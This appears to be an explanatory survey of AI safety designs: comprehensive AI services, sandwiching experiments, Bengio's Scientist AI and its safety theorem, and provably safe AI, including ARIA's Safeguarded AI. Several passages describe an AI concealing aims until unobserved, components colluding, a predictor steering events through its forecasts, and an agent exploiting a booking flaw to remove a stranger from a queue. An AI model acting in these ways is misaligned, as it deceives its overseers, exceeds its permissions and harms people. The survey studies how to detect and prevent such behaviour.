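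Drexler asked which of these controls fail independently, so that their effects multiply, and which share a weakness. He did not claim that they would ensure safety. Metering and narrow lessons share a weakness because both depend on somebody correctly judging what a system could infer from its training, so one misjudgement could defeat both. Restarting from a saved state would still give some protection, because the system could not build on what it had inferred.

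### Comprehensive AI services

By 2019 Drexler no longer thought that limiting a system's knowledge was always necessary. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of machine translation. A superb translator might need to understand history, chemistry and human motives, but its task is only to turn one piece of text into another. Training it for quality and efficiency should direct all that knowledge to translation. Safety in this case depends on the task having an end and using limited resources.

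Drexler calls such a system a service, and his larger proposal is "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. Together, many services could do nearly everything people want from general AI, even though no single one could. When a customer needs something new, other services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. In this model, general intelligence is the ability to keep producing new services.

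In Drexler's model, AI improves through research and development as a whole, where separate systems search for better algorithms, design chips or write tests, rather than through the single agent people often picture, which repeatedly rewrites its own program to become more intelligent. He summed this up as "stable systems build stable systems". A translation system, for example, doesn't need the machinery that created it, and developers can test the finished version thoroughly before release. Drexler thought basic research on algorithms could run quickly with little human guidance, provided people guided the applications that affect the world.

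Omohundro's plan moves in a fixed sequence from one proven system to the next, whereas Drexler expected safety to come from the structure of the services and from experience with behaviour that was "problematic (yet not catastrophic)". He also expected services to arrive before superintelligent agents, which would give people time to build strong defences against any agents that followed.

He also argued that developers would have little reason to build a general agent, because the services could do anything it could. The leading companies have since built general agents and sell them widely, so the incentive to do so was evidently stronger than he thought. But those agents depend heavily on separate tools and on other copies of the model, and people still develop and update them from outside, so the field has adopted some of the structure he proposed, though not his limits on the tasks.

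### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

A combination of safe services may be unsafe. For example, a firm might use one service to find profitable trades, a second to write software, a third to move money, and a fourth to call on the others whenever the firm's balance is below a target that keeps rising. Each of the first three finishes its task and stops, but the whole system pursues money without limit. Drexler warned in 2015 that people could build risky systems from safe components, and in 2019 he wrote that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems. He considered money-maximizers of this kind an especially difficult problem.

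After several months of discussion with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent. Some tasks are hard to divide. To write his critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let the components learn their own ways of dividing a task, but then people would no longer know what each one did. Calling these components "services" would not show that the whole system isn't an agent, since a definition that loose could also cover a lobe of the brain, and a person is still an agent.

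Something also has to choose and combine the services for each new task. Ngo argued that this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Firms would also have a reason to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's execution of it, the company may let the system run itself and tell it to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

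Drexler's model allows two replies. First, the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, such as one that divides up a task and others that criticize the plan. Ngo anticipated this reply and thought the disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete. Second, Drexler doubted that companies would give up strategic decisions. He argued that speed matters in carrying out a plan but quality matters more in choosing one, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well offer people excellent options. This argument is more convincing for a board considering a merger than for a firm that makes thousands of linked decisions a day.

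He also addressed the fear that AI components would conspire against their users. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that meet repeatedly and can see one another's actions. Developers can instead use many systems with different histories and information, keep them from seeing one another's actions, and have each start afresh after a single answer. Some would propose answers and others would look for faults, so a single honest critic could expose a deception. If five critics each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the deception, all five would miss it about 3% of the time.

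The calculation fails if the five critics are copies of one model, because they may all miss the same thing. Drexler's conditions require real diversity, which costs more than running one model many times. Critics also don't necessarily help with the trading firm, where no component is deceptive. The danger there comes from how somebody connected the parts, and the remedy would be to limit what the system as a whole can do.

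### Practising on models that people can still check

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested that researchers could practise on weaker systems. Her example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. It had absorbed so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum, but it tended to imitate those strangers because it was trained to continue text plausibly. She asked how people who knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

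Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it was better than some group of people at a particular task. The model itself could be quite general, as GPT-3 was. She wanted tasks without a simple automatic score. A program can learn the board game Go from wins and losses alone, but people have to judge the quality of advice, summaries and most writing.

Her main suggestion was "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task where the model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less skilled group tries to train the model to the standard the experts would have reached. People who can't program might train a coding model, or people who speak only English might train a translator from French. They may use any help, including other AI systems, except the experts' knowledge. Researchers then compare the result with the experts' standard. Everyone would be in the less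 skilled group's position with a superhuman AI, but here experts can still check the result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment based on this idea, conducted at Anthropic. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others concerned stories of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to examine. With the chatbot's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

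This was a modest test. Each task had 100 questions and five participants, and the researchers excluded one participant per task who had done much better than the rest without help. This fit the design, which needs people who know less than the model, but it left only four people per task. Participants could talk to the chatbot but not retrain it, and an answer key took the place of the experts. The experiment showed that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model, but not that they can align one, and there was no sign that the chatbot was trying to mislead them.

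Later researchers kept using the method Cotra proposed. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) connects it with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model's imperfect labels train a larger one. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language but can't reliably check the code. An expert evaluates the result but doesn't help produce it. The method has become an established way to test supervision techniques, though a good result on one task doesn't show that a technique will work on every model.

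### Whether the lessons carry over

The hardest case for all these plans is a system that behaves well only because it knows people are watching. AI safety researchers call its later change of behaviour a treacherous turn. A weak model may never make such a turn, because it can't tell when people are testing it or doesn't plan far enough ahead. Researchers could then practise on it for years and learn nothing about the failure that worries them most. A stronger model might pass the same tests because it knows people are watching.

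Cotra admitted that her suggested projects were not designed to reveal treachery. She expected smaller instances of it to appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and thought experienced researchers would be more likely to recognize them. She also argued that much of the danger came from more ordinary failures, for which practice would be useful anyway. Drexler similarly predicted that large failures would rarely come before smaller ones. Both expectations are reasonable for engineering in general, but they are less secure for a system with a motive to conceal its early failures, since people may see only those it cannot yet hide.

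Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, but the leading systems now work at expert level in many fields. Cotra foresaw this problem and suggested giving the same AI assistance to a group of experts and a group of ordinary people. If the assistance worked well enough, the two groups should produce similar models. Researchers could also compare a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on what later happened, for example to share prices. She did not want to rely on outcomes for long, because a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that measure them.

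## A predictor that does not act: the Scientist AI design

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, hopes to avoid the problem of concealed goals by training a system without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, he launched LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, in Montreal in June 2025. Scientist AI would know about every field, including how people deceive one another, but its purpose is limited. Its central component only estimates how likely statements are to be true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

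*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger in current systems to how developers train them. Developers first train a language model to continue human-written text, which may teach it human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward the answers people like, which encourages flattery as well as helpfulness. Either stage can produce "implicit agency", or goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Scientist AI would replace both stages.

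### Separating facts from claims

Before training, software would convert all the raw data into two kinds of records. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a flat-earth website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the software would record only that the website made the claim. The system can then separately give the claim itself a probability near zero. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion contextualization. They specify what it must achieve but have not supplied a finished algorithm.

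The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from some initial beliefs and the evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

P₀ is the prior, which represents belief before any data and favours simpler explanations. Dₙ is the dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims only at this posterior. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the evidence may be thin or misleading.

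Most records show only who claimed what, so the Predictor has to infer what is true. The Explainer, another component, generates unobserved statements that might account for the records. When somebody has made a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each statement. Suppose a user asks whether a drug will work, and the Explainer generates the statement that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 70%. It gives the drug a 90% chance of working if the statement is true and 20% if it is false. The overall probability that the drug will work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%.

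LawZero describes this arrangement as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". The Explainer can generate new hypotheses, but the estimator estimates how credible they are. Because the estimator can assess only the hypotheses it receives, the answer may be badly wrong if the Explainer misses an important one.

The scheme also assumes that facts about the world usually help to explain what people say. This is plausible in chemistry, where one property of a compound can account for the results in dozens of papers. It is less plausible in politics, where people often repeat a claim for reasons unrelated to its truth. Bengio and colleagues present it as an assumption to test in any working system.

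### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor that can influence events can be accurate by making its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then throws the game. If developers rewarded a predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, it might learn to do something similar. Scientist AI would therefore train on a fixed dataset, so that nothing that happened because of its answers could affect its score. It could still predict the effects of its answers if someone asked. Later events could enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

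This rule also covers how developers choose between versions. A company that kept the version its customers liked best would be selecting for consequences, even if the training program itself did not reward them.

The formal version of the rule is consequence-invariance. Imagine a list of all possible worlds, and let σ be a one-to-one rearrangement of that list. It must leave the past of every world unchanged and preserve prior probabilities, so that P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

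Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ and every pair of questions it can answer. In words, if two futures have the same past and the prior treats them alike, the predictor must treat them alike too. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior Pₙ has this property. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly lack it, so they ask for it in the training process instead. If J(Q) is the training loss, which measures how far Q is from Pₙ, then J(σQ) must equal J(Q). A training step from σQ to σQ′ must also be exactly as likely as a step from Q to Q′.

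One of their examples shows how consequence invariance can prevent a predictor from using its forecasts to steer events. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. If the published forecast gives a chance of a right step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to 5 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 5. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at position 3 must announce 25% at position −3, which makes the marker more likely to move away from 5.

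The same rule would allow a predictor to keep pushing the marker back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Outside such simple cases, the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the system's language can express them. The paper does not analyse either factor. It also concedes that outsiders would find it hard to verify consequence-invariant training by watching a system's behaviour.

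### A guardrail decision with numbers

The Predictor never decides what to release. Ordinary software around it, the Scaffold, first obtains its answer to the user's question. It then asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H is if the system releases that answer, and how likely H is if it doesn't. The comparison uses log-odds: for a probability p, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The Scaffold withholds the answer if

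logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would cause harm. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm if the estimate is withheld, so suppose it is 1%, and that the threshold α is 0.5. Releasing the estimate then raises the log-odds of harm by −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. This is well above the threshold, so the user receives only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

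The same test can block an AI agent's proposed action, but the fallback is a safe default action rather than silence. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that wants to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. If the patch raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 1.2%, the log-odds rise by only about 0.18 and the agent may go ahead. But if the increases from twenty such actions accumulate, the chance of an outage reaches about 29%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total increase, though they leave open how to divide it among individual decisions.

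Using log-odds also makes the rule stricter for small risks than for large ones. With α at 0.5, the rule would block an action that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 60%. Designers would probably also want an absolute limit on risk in settings that are already dangerous.

A guardrail also needs a description of what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio recount an incident in which an Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail would have stopped this only if its description of harm covered taking a stranger's place. A simple permission check in the booking system would also have stopped it, and Lu and Bengio recommend using the Predictor alongside such checks, independent verification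 and monitoring.

### The safety theorem

A guardrail depends on accurate estimates of harm, but a predictor with a hidden aim could underestimate harm whenever that suited the aim. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, over the whole period of use, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A compared with never answering anything. The posterior Pₙ supplies the probabilities, so a predictor can't pass by underestimating its own risk.

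Training involves chance, so it could produce any of a vast number of predictors. The proof sorts them into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

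The proof starts with each band, where the dangerous fraction is at most C times its initial value, and so at most C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem rules nothing out.

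The inequality needs very little, but a case for safety that uses it needs much more.

| Assumption | What it requires | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded enrichment | One finite C holds for every band and every training step | The inequality |
| No new possibilities | Training gives no probability to any set of predictors that had none at the start | The inequality |
| Rarity | R is very small for the harm in question | A useful limit |
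| Weak enrichment | C is small enough to keep C × R low | A useful limit |
| No stake in outcomes | Scores, updates and the choice of version ignore consequences, and training is consequence-invariant | The argument that C is small |
| Honest target | The training loss is zero for Pₙ and positive for every other predictor | The link between loss and honesty |
| Coverage of harm | Questions about H make up at least a set share of training, and their selection respects the same symmetries | The link between loss and safety |
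| Adequate guardrail | Pₙ itself, behind the guardrail, would stay within A | The wider safety case |
| Audited choices | Every choice the Scaffold makes follows explicit, audited criteria | The wider safety case |
| Neutral inputs | Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer events | The wider safety case |

The framework behind the theorem also assumes that the Predictor trains only on contextualized data and treats its own published answers as actions that affect the future. It further assumes that the models the Predictor considers include a correct one, that the data become informative enough to identify it, and that the same causal laws hold in the future as in the past.

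The central question is whether R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

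The figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the fraction could be far larger. A neural network answers every question with the same weights, so a single mistaken idea, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred had learned that idea, R might be around 1%.

The argument for a small C is that training offers no reward for harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is reasonable for deliberate steering but doesn't establish how often accidents happen, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could show that a proposed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not show that the value is right. The theorem therefore has the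 form of a guarantee but gives no numerical bound. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes it as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

A weaker result does not require C to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach Pₙ, and if Pₙ is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor becomes safe in the limit. This result does not cover a predictor whose training stops before the limit, as all real training does.

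The theorem covers only hidden goals within a single Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, inputs designed to fool the system, several Predictors working together, or agents built around one. It also does not show that Pₙ detects every hazard, since the data may lack the necessary evidence. The network might also encode beliefs that it can't express in words, which the Explainer would not reveal.

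### Plans for experiments

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and none of the research papers that LawZero lists tests a trained Scientist AI. The only experimental paper on the list studies existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence in a text, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but not to whether Scientist AI works.

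In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to help train and evaluate the main components. An early comparison could at least show whether contextualized training makes a model more honest without making it less capable.

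### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can alter the event it concerns, so more than one forecast may turn out to be correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the answer is 10%, funding and effort fall until the true chance is 10%. If it is 90%, the resulting enthusiasm raises the true chance to 90%. An answer of 80% is also self-consistent, but unstable. An AI that picks one of these numbers therefore sets the startup's chance of success, and a capable system might learn to use such choices to get outcomes it prefers.

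One earlier proposal was to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that somebody will read it, so the forecast would describe the wrong world. Bengio and colleagues instead have the Predictor estimate what would follow each possible announcement. An answer q is self-consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where "do" marks something the system does rather than something it observes. If several answers qualify, the Scaffold picks one by an audited rule, such as choosing the one with the least predicted harm. The Predictor has no say in the matter. The rule still favours some outcomes over others, but people can read it and object.

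Heitzig would remove the choice by reporting a set of probabilities. Let f(S) be the chance of success after the AI announces the set S. The announced set must satisfy

S = { f(S′) : S′ ⊆ S },

which means that it contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on all or part of it. Many sets may meet this condition, but a theorem by Knaster and Tarski ensures that one of them lies inside all the others, and the AI must report that one.

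The answer is simple if the AI may report only intervals and people respond predictably. Responding predictably means that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that people never react more extremely to a range of forecasts than they would to the single values in it. The interval then runs from the chance of success without a forecast to the value that repeated forecasts would settle on. If the founder's chance is 40% without a forecast and repeated forecasts would fall to 10%, the AI would report 10% to 40%.

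This leaves out the two optimistic answers, even though either would become true if announced. Heitzig also proposes a variant that includes every self-consistent number. It would report 10% to 90%, which represents the alternatives more fairly but gives the founder very little information. Designers therefore still have to choose between rules, but they can do so before knowing which question a user will ask.

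### Turning the Predictor into an agent

A short program can turn an honest predictor into an agent. The program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve a goal, then carries out the one most likely to succeed. Carrying out the action is the step that separated Karnofsky's agent from his tool. Bengio plans to build something like this. He told Wiblin that the Predictor could estimate the chance that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that a modified form of training could give the resulting agent similar guarantees.

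Choosing actions this way makes errors in the estimates matter more. If the program compares a million actions, the Predictor may have underestimated the danger of the one that scores highest. Bengio wants the same model to serve as both agent and guardrail so that neither learns to exploit the other, but then both would have the same errors.

A user might also get an agent without asking for one. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer if it recognized the danger. But someone who controlled the model could remove the guardrail, and Bengio accepts that technical safety can't prevent this. He told Wiblin that he now considers a small group using AI to seize power more likely than an accidental loss of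 control, and that international agreements are also needed.

Another worry is that goals might appear inside the Predictor anyway. In a LessWrong comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D argued that a powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form some about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could act like persistent goals. The 2026 design allows the Predictor to model itself. To guard against such goals, the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and training penalizes departures from Pₙ. These measures make a long-running scheme harder, but whether they make one rare enough again depends on R.

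Another objection in the LessWrong post is that a system may be unable to learn what causes what without acting. Observations alone may show that two things occur together but not which causes the other. However, the Predictor's training data would include the results of experiments that people had already conducted, and the Scaffold or human scientists could run new ones and add the results to the next dataset. The problem is therefore less serious than it would be for a system that learned only from passive observation. The Predictor would still learn more slowly than an agent that experiments as it trains, which matters if developers are competing.

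### Whether it can arrive in time

Scientist AI may come too late to affect how companies build their most powerful systems. Bengio told Wiblin that the coming year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped to raise hundreds of millions, but a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio notes that the design can reuse existing network architectures, training methods and much of the same data. He also argues that it would be irrational not to try when even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, which is a good reason to fund the work but doesn't speed it up.

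A guardrail for other companies' agents could be ready sooner than a full Scientist AI, especially if LawZero adapts an existing model. But the theorem would not apply to an adapted model, because the 2026 design requires training from scratch. A small guardrail might also have to judge agents much more capable than itself, and such an agent could make a harmful plan look routine.

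## The case for requiring proof of safety

The Scientist AI theorem doesn't quantify the risk. Some researchers think nobody should run a powerful AI system without either a numerical estimate of its risk or a proof that it can't do certain things. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the strictest view, arguing in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to AGI that people can control.

### Why Tegmark and Omohundro insist on proof

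Tegmark and Omohundro reason like computer security engineers, who assume that somebody will eventually find any flaw that exists. Companies train and test models to behave well, but passing those tests shows only that the testers found no flaws. A superintelligent system with bad aims, or a criminal using one, would keep looking for them.

The next step uses Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Suppose the axioms describe a computer and its program exactly, and the statement is that nobody can read the files without a password. If the statement has no proof, it is false in some situation that fits the description, and a capable enough attacker may find that situation. If it has a proof, even a superintelligent attacker can't read the files without a password.

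This shows only that a proof exists for any system that is safe in this sense, not that people need to have found it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs. They still want people to have the proof, because otherwise people would have to rely on evidence. A clever adversary can fake evidence but can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

The argument also covers only what the axioms describe. For example, a description of the software leaves out the chip's power consumption, which an attacker can use to work out a password. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose extending the proofs to hardware, with formal models of tampering and with chips that erase their secret keys when they detect it. Critics doubt that such models can match the physical world closely enough.

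### Hard to find, easy to check

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. A blind search for a 40-step proof with two options at each step has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If the problem can be split into two halves of 20 steps, the search shrinks to 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, or about two million. Checking the finished proof only requires reading its 40 steps once. The proof language MetaMath has a 300-line checker that runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

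The proof can therefore come from an AI that nobody trusts, as in Omohundro's scaffolding strategy. A deceptive AI could still write a program that satisfies the specification but also does something harmful that the specification fails to forbid. So Tegmark and Omohundro let AI discover algorithms, write the code and find the proof, but not write the checker. People keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions.

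Proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis, is a program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only programs whose proofs it has checked. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design program, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety first, so the plot could fail at any stage.

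Someone would have to define "safe for humans" before a DNA synthesizer could require proof of it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier specifications, such as requiring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the AI people finally deploy will generally not be a neural network, because networks look too messy to verify. A network would do the learning, and developers would then turn what it learned into ordinary code. A language model might write the code directly, or a second AI might extract the algorithm from the first one's weights. They admit that a system able to put all its own knowledge into code may already have to be an AGI, and by then it would be too late to prevent some of the dangers they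 fear.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined David Dalrymple, Bengio and others in proposing a broader framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, which accepts either an absolute proof of safety or a bound on the probability of harm. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

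Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ordinary testing cannot cover every situation a model may face. Evaluators ask the model a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. But users can ask other questions, or connect the model to software that calls it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone could test. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, cannot cover them all either, and it takes a great deal of those people's time. Dalrymple instead wants a bound that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family.

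The framework grades verifiers on a numbered scale, and Dalrymple aimed for levels V7 to V9. The strongest results in that range are sound bounds, which the true probability of harm under the world model never exceeds. He also accepted estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that training included a deliberate search for errors. The grades cover only the verifier, so a sound bound calculated from a carelessly built world model is still a poor guide to what will happen.

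### A controller for a power grid

Dalrymple proposed balancing an electricity grid as one application, and a simplified version shows how the parts work together. In Britain the current alternates at about 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose a neural network decides, once a second, how much power a group of large batteries should deliver or absorb.

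The world model consists of equations for how the frequency responds and a description of expected disturbances, such as the sudden loss of any one power station. The specification might be that the frequency has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the range 49.5 to 50.5 Hz within an hour.

For the verifier, one option is a certificate V that gives every state x of the grid a danger score. It must satisfy three conditions:

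- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at least 1 whenever the frequency is outside the permitted range.
- From any state inside the range, the expected score one second later is at most V(x) + c, where c is a small constant.

If all three hold, then from a starting state x₀

P(the frequency leaves the range within T seconds) ≤ V(x₀) + cT.

This is because the expected score at the first violation, or after T seconds if there is none, is at most V(x₀) + cT. That score is at least 1 if there is a violation and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the expected score.

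If V(x₀) is one in ten million and c is one in ten billion, the bound for an hour is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the specification. Over a year, the bound from the same certificate rises to about 0.3%. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to choose the period as carefully as the probability.

Checking the certificate V doesn't require knowing how the neural network makes its decisions or how V was found. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, suggests that AI could learn such certificates where writing one by hand is hopeless. When the checker finds a state that breaks a condition, the AI uses that counterexample in its next attempt. The grid has infinitely many states, so the checker has to reason about whole ranges at once.

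The bound fails if two power stations shut down together and the model allowed for only one. For this reason, Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the model, which should be written in a language that they can read and software can check. Ammann adds a monitor that compares events with the model while the system runs. Ammann also describes controllers with a backup, where the certificate covers the whole combination. The specification needs an audit too, because if the controller could also disconnect customers, it might hold the frequency steady by cutting power to a hospital.

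Engineers can look for omissions like this because they already understand the grid well and a battery controller has few possible actions. A general assistant can affect almost anything its users care about, so its world model would have to cover almost everything.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest UK-funded test of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, first directed by Dalrymple, aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. It had three strands, each meant to answer a common objection.

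| Strand | Objection | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can specify safety in the real world | Software that lets experts model their own systems and check AI-written proofs | Expanded |
| Machine learning | Verified AI would not be competitive | A learned controller, tested in simulation, that carries a safety bound and outperforms uncertified ones | Cancelled |
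| Applications | Nobody would use it | A working deployment in a critical industry | Redirected to cybersecurity |

The plan called for success in at least one narrow domain, such as electricity balancing, supply chains or clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped this would also change international politics. In his simplified model, rival countries would have reason to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if the whole effort took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. A profitable bounded system would help persuade governments that both conditions could be met. Nine British teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

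ARIA then changed direction twice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the £18 million machine-learning strand just before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon supply the abilities he had planned to pay for, and the money went to the tools instead.

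The second change was to the applications. The programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that ARIA cancelled its next call for projects that control physical systems because progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might stay out of public hands. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Under her thesis, the programme focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

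ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Under its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, which is still open, a separate team will attack each verified system. Ammann cites an encouraging precedent from DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Her programme ends in late 2027, and she hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

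This is a sensible response to AI that can find flaws in software, but it tests less of the original idea. A proof that a firewall blocks unauthorised traffic holds against both human and AI attackers, but it doesn't limit what an AI system does elsewhere. The cancelled call might have shown whether a learned controller could come with a guarantee in a working industry. One of the earlier teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals as well as building mathematical models. This suggests that a world model needs a lot of local knowledge.

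### What cheap proofs have changed

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon find proofs much faster than people could. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Around 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

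The cost has also fallen. According to the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI said that ten earlier results, each with a Lean proof, cost less than $2,000 apiece in computing, but it did not report how much it spent on failures. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers.

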